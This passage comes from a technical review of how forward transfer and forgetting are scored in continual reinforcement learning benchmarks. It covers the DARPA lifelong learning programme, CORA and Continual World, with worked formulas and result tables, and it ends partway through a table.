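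M12 lost 60 points on tasks it had learned, which is severe forgetting, yet its average backward transfer was 1.20, above 1 and so nominally an improvement. The standard deviation is larger than the average, so the 1.20 isn't reliably different from 1. Using a ratio makes this mismatch more likely, because losses can only lower it from 1 towards 0, while gains can raise it to 5 or 10, so a few large gains can outweigh many losses in the average.

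Baker and colleagues interpret the fall in sample efficiency from M15 to M18 as evidence of a trade-off between learning quickly and remembering robustly. This evidence is weak because the M15 figure has a standard deviation of 1.96.

### Condensed and dispersed orders

The programme also tested whether the order of tasks matters. In a condensed scenario, the agent trains on each version of each task once, in a block long enough to master it. In a dispersed scenario, it gets the same total training in three rounds. Each round includes every version once, in a new random order, with blocks about a third as long, so the agent switches tasks roughly three times as often.

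The results for HRL's driving system come from 33 condensed and 30 dispersed lifetimes. Its three tasks were driving a car, riding a motorcycle and riding a motorcycle in the opposite lane, with two variants of each. The agent earned reward for moving towards its destination and speeding up within its lane, and lost reward for collisions.

| | Condensed | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | 10.02 ± 4.92 | 10.71 ± 2.78 |
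| Performance maintenance | −0.24 ± 5.73 | −2.21 ± 3.16 |
| Backward transfer | 1.19 ± 0.26 | 1.10 ± 0.15 |
| Relative performance | 2.49 ± 1.31 | 1.85 ± 0.71 |
| Sample efficiency | 10.02 ± 13.88 | 6.25 ± 3.12 |

Baker and colleagues write that every score was lower in the dispersed scenario, but mean forward transfer was higher there. They also report a p-value of 0.089 for a drop in forward transfer. Their test compares ranks rather than averages, so a few condensed lifetimes with very low scores could have pulled down the condensed mean without changing the test result much. The evidence for a difference in forward transfer is weak. The drop in relative performance is better supported (p = 0.038).

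The formula gives a reason to expect forward transfer to behave differently from the other scores. By the end of the first dispersed round, the agent has trained on every task once, so the remaining two-thirds of its training doesn't affect forward transfer, though it does affect the other four scores. The transfer that does count comes from blocks a third as long, which give the agent less chance to learn something that helps on new tasks.

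The HRL team suspected that SCP++, its component for preventing forgetting, was part of the problem. SCP++ limits changes to what the network has learned. In a dispersed scenario, the early blocks are too short for the agent to learn any task well, so SCP++ preserves mediocre behaviour and then hinders further learning when the task returns. The team cut its strength to a tenth and reran 15 matched lifetimes. The weaker protection apparently reduced forgetting, as performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 (p = 0.055). Relative performance also rose, from 1.57 to 2.07 (p = 0.022), but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Forward transfer barely changed, from 9.96 to 9.52.

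The StarCraft results followed a similar pattern. When SRI's final agent alternated between tasks instead of training on each in one long block, its relative performance fell from 1.17 to 0.91 and its performance maintenance from −3.05 to −6.13. Its forward transfer rose from 1.42 to 1.85, but the standard deviation was 1.38, so the rise means little. The team had expected high forward transfer even from an ordinary learner, because four of the six task variants involved combat and had similar rewards.

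SRI's agent also transfers knowledge through a separate policy that combines what it has learned from earlier tasks, as Sur, Daniels and colleagues (2022) explain in *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy Games*. The agent follows this policy's advice for more than 80% of its actions at the start of a new block, and for less than 20% by halfway through. The advice should help it explore more sensibly and learn faster. But the advice begins only when training on the new task begins, so any benefit shows up in relative performance and not in the programme's forward-transfer score.

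### Passing the threshold

Baker and colleagues used a passing threshold of 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for the other scores. Of the 18 configurations of the five systems they tested, 13 scored significantly above the threshold for forward transfer, compared with 3 for performance maintenance. They attributed this difference to the trade-off between plasticity and stability.

I think much of the gap comes from where the scores start. Forward transfer is measured from an agent that has never trained on the task and so has plenty of room to improve, while performance maintenance is measured from one that has just finished training on it and has plenty of room to get worse. The statistical test also requires a result significantly greater than the passing mark, so an agent with perfect memory, whose performance maintenance is exactly zero, would fail.

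Across the programme's results, forward transfer had a correlation of 0.45 with relative performance, the strongest of any pair of metrics, and 0.01 with sample efficiency. An agent's performance on a task before training on it did not predict how efficiently it then learned the task, at least by the programme's rather noisy measure of efficiency.

### The recovery score that failed

The programme also tried to measure how quickly an agent gets back to its old level when a task returns. New and colleagues take the average score over the last 10% of a training block as the agent's final level. When the agent next trains on that task, the drop from this level is the droop, and the training it needs to get back there is the recovery time. Recovery time is a time to threshold, where the threshold is the agent's own earlier performance. It is zero if the agent starts above its old level, and the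 length of the block plus one if the agent never gets back to it.

A lifelong learner should recover faster as it gains experience. To test this, New and colleagues fit a line to an agent's successive recovery times and reverse the sign of the slope. The result is called performance recovery, and a positive score means the agent's recovery times are getting shorter. Recovery times of 400, 300 and 200 drives give a slope of −100 and a performance recovery of 100. To limit the effect of extreme values, they recommend the Theil–Sen estimator, which takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points.

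The team used this score in its evaluations and found it highly variable and not very informative. Baker and colleagues give several reasons in their discussion.

The score needs many repetitions of each task. In a dispersed scenario, each version of a task occurs three times, which gives two recovery times, so the slope of the fitted line is only the difference between two noisy numbers. In a condensed scenario, no version occurs twice, so there are no recovery times to fit.

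Some agents also never got back to their old level. Baker and colleagues had assumed that performance "can and will 'bounce back'", and they connect its failure to do so with evidence that a deep reinforcement-learning agent's earliest experience can limit how good it eventually becomes. If an agent never recovers, its recovery time is the length of the block plus one, which depends only on how the experiment was set up.

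It was also unclear what level an agent should have to return to, because the target changes to match the agent's latest final level. Suppose an agent finishes its first block on a task with a score of 80. In the second block, which lasts 1,000 drives, it never gets back to 80 and finishes at 60, so its recovery time is 1,001. In the third block it only has to reach 60, which takes 300 drives. Its performance recovery is 701, an excellent score even though the agent has become worse. An agent that finishes at 40, then 60, then 80 has to reach a higher level each time and could easily get a negative score.

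Noise makes these problems worse because it enters at every stage. Noisy scores set the target, a noisy curve determines when the agent reaches it, and the slope then depends on a handful of these times. Baker and colleagues considered a statistical test designed for such variable data, but it needed too much computing. They advise caution with any score computed from other scores in this way, and suggest setting a simple performance threshold for each environment to establish whether an agent has learned a task at all. A fixed threshold would also stop the target from moving, making recovery time at a single task switch much easier to interpret.

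### The same name for a ratio of training times

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, where New and several of the other contributors worked, still distributes code for the programme's scores. Its project page, *Lifelong Learning Machines*, lists a Python library called L2Metrics that calculates them. Descriptions of the scores can be less precise than the code. *L2Explorer* (2022), which introduced the environment Argonne used, describes forward transfer as "a measure of learning improvement for a task" given experience on a different one. That description would fit an area-based score or a comparison of learning speeds as well as it fits a jumpstart.

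In May 2026, three researchers at the same laboratory cited both metric papers and used the name for a different quantity. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained two language-model architectures, BERT and ALBERT, on a sequence of three symbol puzzles. This was supervised learning, with correct answers provided, and not reinforcement learning. They define forward transfer as

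(epochs to reach 90% accuracy on puzzle 1) / (epochs to reach 90% accuracy on puzzle 2)

where an epoch is one pass through the training data. A network that needs 40 epochs for puzzle 1 and 10 for puzzle 2 has a forward transfer of 4.

This is a ratio of times to threshold. It needs no from-scratch baseline because the puzzles have the same structure with different symbols. They should be equally hard for a new network, so the time on puzzle 1 can stand in for the time a new network would need on puzzle 2. That wouldn't work for a car and a motorcycle, where a shorter second time might only mean that the second vehicle is easier to drive.

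For the same network, one definition can show transfer where the other shows none. A network that starts puzzle 2 at chance level but learns it four times as fast has a forward transfer of 4 under Redman and colleagues' definition and about 1 under the DARPA ratio. META-KFO behaved roughly this way. A network that starts puzzle 2 at 80% accuracy but takes as long as before to reach 90% would have a high DARPA score and a ratio of 1 under Redman and colleagues' definition. Their ratio is also undefined if the network never reaches 90%, and the full-sized BERT failed to learn the later puzzles in one of four runs. Both ratios equal 1 when there is no transfer and exceed 1 when transfer is positive, so the number alone doesn't show which one a paper used.

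## Transfer before any training on the new task: the CORA benchmarks

Academic researchers struggle to compare methods for continual reinforcement learning because earlier teams often kept their code private and the experiments need more computing power than most universities have. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2022) tried to reduce both problems with a free software package that contains four sets of tasks, five learning methods and a few scores. One of the scores, zero-shot forward transfer, is a form of jumpstart. Like the DARPA programme's score, it compares two test results on a task that the agent has not yet trained on, a design chosen mainly to save computing power.

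### Four sets of tasks and five methods

CORA's experiments follow the standard design, in which one agent trains on a fixed sequence of task blocks, each with a set length in frames (game images). In most of the experiments, the agent repeats the whole sequence, and each pass is called a cycle. CORA tests the agent on every task, including those it hasn't reached yet.

The Atari set is Space Invaders, Krull, Beam Rider, Hero, Star Gunner and Ms. Pac-Man, a sequence that DeepMind researchers had used before. The agent plays each game for 50 million frames. The games look different and require different skills, so the sequence is a severe test of forgetting. The DeepMind teams ran five cycles, but Powers and colleagues were limited to two, which took 129 hours per run on a single GPU.

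Procgen is a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. CORA's Procgen sequence is Climber, Dodgeball, Ninja, Starpilot, Bigfish and Fruitbot, with 5 million frames per game and five cycles. The agent trains on 200 levels of each game, but the tests can use any level the game can generate.

The MiniHack set has 15 navigation tasks from the dungeon game NetHack. The agent trains on an easy version of each task and is tested on a harder one, such as a 15-by-15 room instead of a 5-by-5 room. All the tasks use the same graphics, so the agent can't easily recognise a task switch.

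CHORES consists of four sequences of three tasks each in a realistic simulated home. In one sequence, the agent puts a hand towel in the bath in three different bathrooms. In another, it washes a fork, then a knife, then a spoon. The agent's input includes a picture of the goal. It gets only about 1 million frames per task, a first attempt to reflect how little experience a real robot could gather.

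IMPALA, the simplest of the five methods, is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and using it alone amounts to fine-tuning. The other four build on it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and online EWC is a variant of it. Progress and Compress (P&C) learns each task in one network and then transfers what it learned to a second. CLEAR keeps a sample of all past experience in a replay buffer and trains on equal amounts of old and new data.

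### One formula with two names

Let r(i, j) be the agent's return on task i at the end of the block on task j, so that r(i, j − 1) is its return on task i just before that block. Let Mᵢ be the highest return the agent reaches on task i during the run. If the agent has already trained on task i,

forgetting(i, j) = 10 × (r(i, j − 1) − r(i, j)) / |Mᵢ|

and if it has not yet trained on task i,

transfer(i, j) = 10 × (r(i, j) − r(i, j − 1)) / |Mᵢ|

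The factor of 10 only makes the tables narrower, since 4.2 takes up less space than 0.42. Suppose an agent's best return is 10 on both Climber and Ninja, a later game. If a block of training on Dodgeball lowers its return on Climber from 8 to 5, the forgetting score is 3, a loss of 30% of the best return. If the same block raises its return on Ninja from 1 to 3, the transfer score is 2.

The formulas differ only in sign. A negative forgetting score means the agent improved at an old task, and a negative transfer score means it got worse at a task it had not yet trained on.

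The DARPA programme's contrast uses the same two measurements but divides by their sum. CORA's denominator is an absolute value, so its score keeps the right sign when returns are negative, unlike Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio. But Mᵢ depends on how well the agent learns the task later, so a worse learner gets a higher score for the same head start. If a block raises the return on a new task by 5 points, an agent that eventually reaches 50 on that task gets a transfer score of 1, while one that never gets past 10 gets a score of 5.

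### The untrained baseline

For the first block in a sequence, the "before" measurement comes from an untrained network. This baseline takes very little computing because it needs only test episodes. Powers and colleagues accept that comparing with agents trained on each task alone might measure forward transfer most accurately, but it would effectively double the computing. A Procgen run takes about 54 hours and they ran each method 20 times, so from-scratch baselines could add around 1,000 hours per method.

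Like the DARPA programme's score, CORA's misses any gain in learning speed, because an untrained network shows how well an agent performs without earlier experience but not how fast such an agent would learn. Earlier training can also give an agent useful skills without affecting its first test. In a game that gives no points until the player has combined several skills, an agent with most of those skills scores the same as one with none.

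The untrained network can also be a very weak baseline. In CORA's tests, the agents generally take whichever action their network rates highest, with no randomness. An untrained network may then repeat one action for a whole episode, so almost any training that gets the agent moving around will look like transfer.

Testing every task during every block also requires a lot of testing as the sequence grows. A sequence of 15 tasks has 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of task and block. In the doctoral thesis *Continual Robot Learning*, Powers (2023) points out that the amount of testing needed for such scores grows with the square of the number of tasks, and proposes alternatives for which it grows only in proportion to that number. With the older scores, researchers also had to rerun the experiment from the beginning to add a task, which is a serious problem with physical robots because every test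 takes real time.

### The preprint and the final version

The formulas above come from the published paper. The first preprint, *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), used cumulative scores. It measured forgetting relative to the agent's best return at the end of any earlier block, and transfer always relative to the untrained network. The published version compares returns just before and just after a single block, to isolate the effect of that block, and calls the forgetting score "isolated forgetting". It keeps the name "zero-shot forward transfer", although the formula changed.

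Suppose an agent's return on task A peaks at 10 after training on A, then is 4 after each of the next three blocks. The preprint's formula gives forgetting scores of 6, 6 and 6, an average of 6. The final formula gives 6, 0 and 0, an average of 2, because the agent lost the skill only once.

The change in formula probably explains much of the fall in MiniHack transfer between the two versions, from 4.3 to 0.6 for IMPALA and from 3.1 to 0.5 for CLEAR. The final version also used twice as many runs, so the formula may not account for the whole fall. Anyone comparing a new method with CORA's published scores needs to check which version the scores come from.

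### Heavy forgetting and little transfer

The table gives the final version's averages over all pairs of tasks. Powers and colleagues ran only IMPALA and CLEAR on MiniHack.

| | Forgetting, Atari | Forgetting, Procgen | Forgetting, MiniHack | Transfer, Atari | Transfer, Procgen | Transfer, MiniHack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| EWC | 0.3 | 0.7 | n/a | 0.1 | −0.2 | n/a |
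| Online EWC | 1.6 | 1.1 | n/a | 0.0 | −0.1 | n/a |
| P&C | 1.8 | 0.5 | n/a | 0.0 | 0.1 | n/a |
| CLEAR | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The forgetting averages understate how much an agent forgets right after a task switch. On Atari, IMPALA lost between 38% and 85% of its best return on a game during the next block, with an average loss of 62%. The overall figure of 2.3, or 23%, is much lower because it includes later blocks, when the agent had little return left to lose.

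EWC has the lowest forgetting score on Atari, but it learned the later games badly. Its final return was 0 on Hero and 140 on Star Gunner, compared with about 33,600 and 56,400 for CLEAR. EWC had nothing to forget on Hero, so its forgetting scores for that game are all zero, which lowers its average. CLEAR's forgetting score of 0.7 is more impressive because CLEAR did learn these games.

Atari and Procgen show almost no transfer on average, which Powers and colleagues expected because the games have little in common. Transfer on MiniHack is clearly positive, though they call it minor, and most of it comes from training on the first task, a plain room. After IMPALA trained on that task, its return on the 14 later tasks rose by an average of 5.1, or 51% of its best return. They suggest that the agent learned the basics of moving around. Training on each later task produced average transfer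 between −0.9 and 0.5, with one exception.

The exception is HideNSeek, in which the agent avoids a monster. Its average transfer is 2.7, nearly all of which comes from a gain of 5.2 on the next task, HideNSeek-Lava. But both tasks use the same test environment, so this gain mostly measures improvement on the HideNSeek test itself.

Both agents also learned the later tasks poorly in MiniHack, the sequence with the clearest zero-shot transfer. Powers and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, but without a from-scratch baseline, it's hard to rule out that some of those tasks were too difficult for a new agent to learn in the same time.

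### Climber, Dodgeball and Ninja

An average near zero can also come from large effects that cancel out. On Procgen, training on Climber helped with two later games, but Dodgeball came next in the sequence.

| | Climber to Ninja | Dodgeball to Ninja | Climber to Bigfish | Dodgeball to Bigfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 3.0 | −4.2 | 1.1 | −2.0 |
| EWC | 2.3 | −3.3 | 3.8 | −4.3 |
| Online EWC | 4.5 | −4.3 | 1.8 | −2.7 |
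| P&C | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| CLEAR | 3.2 | −3.3 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

Climber and Ninja are both platform games, so transfer between them makes sense. The gain on Bigfish is more surprising. Powers and colleagues suggest that it comes from the side-on view that Climber and Bigfish share, or from the skill of collecting things, since the player gathers stars in Climber and eats other fish in Bigfish.

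Each block starts where the previous one ended, so a task's transfer scores add up to its total jumpstart over an untrained network. For IMPALA on Ninja, the total is 3.0 − 4.2 = −1.2, meaning that the agent was worse at Ninja than an untrained network when it started training on the game. If Ninja had come straight after Climber, the agent would have had a jumpstart of 30% of its best return.

CORA divides this total by the number of earlier blocks, so long sequences produce small averages. IMPALA's scores for River-Narrow, the tenth MiniHack task, add up to 3.6, a substantial jumpstart, but average only 0.4 over the nine earlier blocks. The sum is more useful for a single task switch.

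Average forgetting scores have the same problem. Online EWC's return on Climber fell by 4.6 during training on Dodgeball, rose by 3.3 during Ninja and fell by 3.4 during Starpilot. Its average forgetting score for Climber is 0.7.

### Good scores without any learning

On CHORES, the agents learned very little. Solving even the easier chores requires a return of at least 12, but most final returns were close to zero or negative. Powers and colleagues describe the forgetting and transfer scores as less meaningful here.

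On CHORES, an agent that repeats a bad action for the whole episode can get a return as low as −10. If it merely stops doing this, it can get a high transfer score without learning any chore. P&C's final return was exactly zero in all three bathrooms, even though its forgetting score of 0.0 and transfer score of 3.2 would normally suggest an agent that remembers everything and applies it in new rooms. P&C also had the highest average transfer score in any CORA experiment, 5.4 on the cutlery sequence, where its final returns ranged from −3.0 to −6.2 and a solution takes a return of 18.

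### When the tasks come round again

CORA's agents usually repeat their task sequences, but Powers and colleagues calculate forgetting and transfer only for the first cycle, because the two are hard to tell apart once the sequence repeats. If an agent trains on A, B, C, A, B, C, the first block on C falls between two blocks on A. If training on C makes the agent worse at A, that is both forgetting of an earlier task and negative transfer to a later one.

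Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, therefore use one score for every pair of tasks, whatever their order. They call it Final Transfer:

final transfer(i, j) = 10 × (r(i, j) − r(i, j − 1)) / |Mᵢ|

This is CORA's transfer formula, but it also applies to tasks the agent already knows and to the one it is currently training on. Losses are negative here but positive in CORA's forgetting score. Both scores are written F, so an F of 3 means a 30% loss in CORA and a 30% gain in the newer paper.

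Final Transfer depends only on the returns at the two ends of a block, so it misses any loss that the agent recovers from in between. Poole and colleagues add a second score, Worst Transfer, which replaces the return at the end of the block with the lowest return during it:

worst transfer(i, j) = 10 × (lowest return on i during block j − r(i, j − 1)) / |Mᵢ|

Suppose an agent's best return on a task is 10. Its return is 8 before it trains on another task, drops to 1 halfway through that training and ends at 8.5. Final Transfer is 0.5, a small gain, and Worst Transfer is −7. Worst Transfer matters more for a robot that has to keep doing the first task while it trains on the second.

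The experiments tested both scores on deep Q-networks (DQN), agents that estimate the return from each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Each agent went through five related tasks four times during training, and every experiment was run ten times. One sequence of tasks used MiniHack rooms, another used Flappy Bird with progressively narrower gaps, and the third used Catcher, a game in which the player catches fruit that falls faster with each task.

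The rooms provide an example of a loss that recovered. In the second cycle, during the block on task 5, DQN's return on task 2 fell by 0.6 at its lowest point but ended 0.85 higher than it began. On Catcher, the averages for DQN differ even more:

| Task in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Transfer | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.53 | −0.30 |
| Worst Transfer | −0.92 | −1.25 | −0.32 | −0.71 | −1.24 |

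Recovery explains little of this gap. In the first cycle, the block on task 4 changed the returns on the five tasks by −3.52, −2.07, 3.10, 4.18 and 1.49. The average is positive because gains on task 4 and its neighbours outweigh the losses on tasks 1 and 2. Worst Transfer is the same as Final Transfer for tasks 1 and 2, so the agent's returns on both were lowest when the block ended. Final Transfer measured those losses correctly, but averaging across the five tasks hid them, as in CORA.

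Worst Transfer tends to be negative even if training has no effect, because the lowest of several noisy test results will usually be below the true level. More frequent tests tend to make it more negative. The score also doesn't measure how long a loss lasted.

Scoring the task in training was useful because it showed an agent getting worse at a task while practising it, which CORA's formulas don't measure. When DQN trained on the first room task again in the second cycle, its return on that task fell by 1.76 by the end of the block. Poole and colleagues think this happened because the replay buffer was still full of experience from task 5 when the block began.

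Even together, the two scores are hard to interpret without the returns. Qreg, one of the methods in the study, penalises the network when its estimates for old tasks move away from stored values. Its average Worst Transfer on the rooms never fell below −0.13, while DQN's fell as low as −0.50. But Qreg's average return on task 1 was 0.53, below DQN's 0.69, because in some runs it never learned the task and so had nothing to forget. Poole and colleagues then changed Qreg to collect and refresh the stored values throughout training and to apply the penalty from the start. Its average return on task 1 rose to 0.94, with almost no change in Worst Transfer on the rooms.

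## Transfer as the area between two learning curves: Continual World

Powers and colleagues left from-scratch baselines out of CORA to save computing. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that needs little enough computing to include them, because it has only ten different tasks and one set of baseline runs can be reused for every method. The baselines provide a full learning curve for comparison, so forward transfer can be measured over a whole task block. An agent that starts badly but then learns quickly therefore still gets a good score, unlike in CORA or the DARPA programme.

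Continual World also argued that researchers had concentrated too much on forgetting, and that many methods reduced forgetting by making it harder for the agent to learn anything new.

### Ten tasks for one robot arm

The tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Wołczyk and colleagues picked ten that were neither too easy nor too hard for a new agent to learn in 1 million steps. They include hammering, closing a tap, placing an object on a shelf and unplugging a peg. In every task, the agent observes 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, objects and goal, and controls the arm with 4 numbers. An attempt succeeds if the object ends up close enough to its goal. The training rewards differ from task to task, but the researchers measure success rates, which need no rescaling.

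The main sequence, called CW20, consists of ten tasks in a fixed order and then the same ten again. The agent learns with SAC for 1 million steps each time a task appears. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers test it ten times on every task. They ran each method 20 times, and one run took about 100 hours on an 8-core computer without a graphics processor.

At each task switch, the researchers empty the replay buffer, and the agent takes random actions for its first 10,000 steps. The agent also gets a new output layer, or head, on top of the shared network, even if it trained on the same task in the first pass. Because the new head is untrained, the agent's first attempts are poor no matter how useful its earlier experience was. A jumpstart score would therefore show almost no transfer, and any benefit has to appear in how the agent learns after the switch.

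### Dividing by the room for improvement

Let AUC be the area under the agent's learning curve on a task during its block, divided by the length of the block. Since the curve shows success rates, AUC is just the average success rate over the block. Let AUC_b be the same quantity for the from-scratch baseline. Area-based forward transfer is then

FT = (AUC − AUC_b) / (1 − AUC_b)

The denominator is the largest possible gain over the baseline. If the baseline averages 0.6 and the agent 0.7, the agent has gained 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, so FT is 0.25. Wołczyk and colleagues average FT over all the tasks in the sequence.

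FT can't exceed 1, which would require the agent to succeed at every attempt from the first step of the block. The lower limit depends on the task. An agent that never succeeds has an AUC of 0, so its FT is −AUC_b/(1 − AUC_b), which is close to 0 if the task is hard for the baseline and far below 0 if it is easy. A smaller drop in success also lowers FT more when the task is easier for the baseline, as the table shows for an agent whose average success rate is 0.05 below the baseline's. The last column gives Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio, which has the same numerator but divides by the baseline's area.

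| AUC_b | Lowest possible FT | FT after a loss of 0.05 | Transfer ratio after a loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| 0.48 | −0.92 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | −9.00 | −0.50 | −0.06 |

The transfer ratio magnifies differences on hard tasks, whereas FT magnifies them on easy ones, so a single easy task can dominate an agent's average FT. An agent with an FT of 0.5 on four tasks and −2 on a fifth has an average FT of zero, even though it learned the first four better than a new agent would.

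FT is undefined if the baseline succeeds at every attempt, so Wołczyk and colleagues avoided trivial tasks. They acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings, as Taylor's baselines did in Keepaway. The score also depends on the length of the block.

### Forgetting at the end of the sequence

Continual World's forgetting score for a task is

F = (success rate at the end of the task's own block) − (success rate at the end of the whole sequence)

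If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at the end of its block on hammering and 20% of the time at the end of the sequence, F is 0.7. F covers all the later blocks, whereas CORA's score measures the change over one. F therefore doesn't show when the agent lost the skill, or whether it lost and regained it. Earlier tasks also have more time to be forgotten. In CW20, 19 blocks follow the first task and none follow the last, so the last task's F is always zero.

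The definition does have a useful consequence. If we average it over all the tasks, we get

final success = success at the end of each task's own block − forgetting

So adding the forgetting score to the final success rate shows how well the agent originally learned the tasks.

### The results from 2021

The table gives averages for CW20. The fourth column is the sum of the two before it.

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success at end of own block | Forward transfer |
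|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning ended with a success rate of one task in twenty, as we would expect from an agent that can only do its latest task. But it had learned each task almost as well as PackNet did, and its forward transfer was slightly higher.

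PackNet avoids forgetting by reserving part of the network for each task. After each block of CW20, it selects the 5% of weights that matter most for the task, retrains them briefly and freezes them. PackNet requires the designer to know the number of tasks in advance, and the agent to be given the identity of the current task.

L2 is a simpler version of EWC that penalises changes to all the weights equally. Both methods prevented forgetting, but the agent learned the later tasks less well. Wołczyk and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise final success, not forward transfer. A weaker penalty would probably have given more forgetting and better transfer, so L2's transfer score of −0.71 is partly a result of this tuning.

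Perfect Memory keeps all past experience in the replay buffer and trains on it throughout. It had the worst forward transfer in the table, even though CLEAR, which also replays old experience, was among the best methods in CORA. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the critic, the network that estimates returns. With the other methods in the table, the critic only has to fit the current task, but with replay it has to fit all the tasks seen so far at once.

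Perfect Memory also shows how much the lower limit of FT can vary. In both passes, its FT was −2.92 on the pushing task and −0.24 on the shelf task. Its forgetting score was zero on both tasks, so it almost certainly never learned either of them, and these values are the lower limits. The baseline must therefore have averaged about 0.74 on pushing and 0.19 on the shelf task. Complete failure lowered FT twelve times as much on pushing because pushing is easier for a new agent to learn.

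FT also includes differences unrelated to transfer. Agents start the first task with no earlier experience, so FT there should be about zero, but fine-tuning scored 0.13, Perfect Memory 0.43 and PackNet −0.49. Perfect Memory trained on larger batches of data than the other methods, which probably helped it learn faster. PackNet needed very small updates to keep training from breaking down, and this may have slowed its learning. The 0.13 for fine-tuning, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.20, has no such obvious explanation.

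Task order also matters. With a single pass through the ten tasks, fine-tuning had an FT of 0.32, PackNet 0.21 and EWC 0.05. Averaged over 20 random orders of the same tasks, these fell to 0.17, −0.04 and −0.31. PackNet still had the highest final success, despite its slightly negative transfer.

### How much transfer to expect

An FT of 0.20 could be close to the maximum possible on these tasks or far below it. To find out, Wołczyk and colleagues measured transfer for every ordered pair of the ten tasks. They trained an agent on one task for 1 million steps, then on another, and calculated FT for the second. The 100 values form a transfer matrix.

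Most of the values are positive, and the average is 0.28. FT depends much more on the second task than on the first. Averaged over all first tasks, FT is 0.59 for pushing an object back and 0.52 for unplugging a peg, but −0.05 for ordinary pushing. The averages for each first task range only from 0.20 to 0.39. Some of this pattern may come from the formula, because the baseline and the denominator both depend only on the second task.

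The matrix gives a reference level for a whole sequence, which is the average over all tasks of the highest FT from any earlier task in the sequence, with the first task counted as zero. The argument is that an agent that remembered everything useful should do at least as well on each task as one that had trained only on the best single earlier task. The reference level for CW20 is 0.46, more than double what fine-tuning and PackNet achieved. An agent could in principle exceed it by combining what it learned from several tasks.

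The reference level of 0.46 may be somewhat too high. Many values in the matrix have wide confidence intervals, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. The error is probably too small to explain the whole gap.

The gap is wider in the second pass through the tasks. The agent has already trained on every task by then, so transfer should increase, and the reference level calculated from the matrix does rise, from about 0.43 in the first pass to 0.50 in the second. But fine-tuning's actual FT fell from 0.32 to 0.08, and PackNet's fell from 0.21 to 0.17. On pushing, fine-tuning's FT fell from −0.11 to −0.79. One possible cause is a loss of plasticity, which researchers have studied in more detail with repeated Atari games. Wołczyk and colleagues also suggest that the methods may interfere with exploration.

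### Poor transfer from a task to itself

The transfer matrix includes pairs in which both tasks are the same. An agent that trains on a task for 1 million steps and then continues training on it should have an FT close to 1. The average FT for these pairs was 0.38, and for pushing it was −0.01, so an agent that had already learned to push did no better than a new one.

To find the cause, Wołczyk and colleagues changed the procedure one step at a time. Keeping the same output head made no difference on average. Keeping both the head and the replay buffer's contents raised average FT from 0.38 to 0.58, and FT for pushing rose to 0.64. Keeping the head and letting the agent use its existing policy for the first 10,000 steps, instead of random actions, raised the average to 0.61.

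This seems to happen because the agent starts the new block with an empty buffer and fills it with the results of random actions. Training on data so unlike the skilled behaviour its networks had learned to produce then damages the skill. In any experiment with an off-policy algorithm, a low FT after a switch may therefore partly reflect what the researchers did to the buffer. Keeping the old data isn't an easy fix when the task really has changed, because some of it may then be wrong.

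The buffer effect also distorts the reference level. For pushing, the best predecessor was a task in which the arm pulls with a stick (FT 0.19), rather than pushing itself (FT −0.01). We would expect each task's best predecessor in the second pass to be the same task in the first pass.

### When a task in between removes the benefit

Forgetting can also reduce transfer if the agent forgets something that would have helped with a later task. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with eight short sequences of tasks A, B and C, using the matrix to choose cases in which A helped a lot with C and B helped less or did harm. The table gives FT on task C for two of the sequences and the average of all eight.

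| Sequence | A, then C | B, then C | A, B, C with fine-tuning | A, B, C with PackNet | A, B, C with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer, close window, close tap | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Close window, press handle, unplug peg | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Average of all eight | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

With fine-tuning, training on B removed at least half of A's benefit in four sequences and almost none in the other four. In the sequence that ends with closing the tap, the agent did worse than one trained on B alone.

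The methods that prevent forgetting were no better at preserving the benefit. In the sequence that ends with the peg, PackNet and EWC lost most of it, while fine-tuning kept nearly all of it, even though fine-tuning usually destroys an agent's ability to do earlier tasks. The part of the network that helps with a later task is apparently not the same as the part that lets the agent perform the earlier one, so a forgetting score is a poor measure of how much useful knowledge remains.

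The size of the erosion is less certain, because Wołczyk and colleagues chose the sequences using the same matrix that provides the values for A then C and B then C. Picking the largest gaps from noisy data tends to exaggerate them. All four sequences in which fine-tuning kept A's benefit end with unplugging a peg or pushing an object back, the two tasks that nearly any earlier task helps with.

### Which part of the agent carries the transfer

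Besides the critic, a SAC agent has an actor, which chooses its actions. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) used the same 100 pairs of tasks to find out which parts of the agent were responsible for transfer. They carried over one part at a time from the first task to the second and replaced the others with new ones. They also tested the effect of exploration by letting the agent use its old policy instead of random actions for the first 10,000 steps.

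| Carried over | Average FT | Pairs with clearly positive FT |
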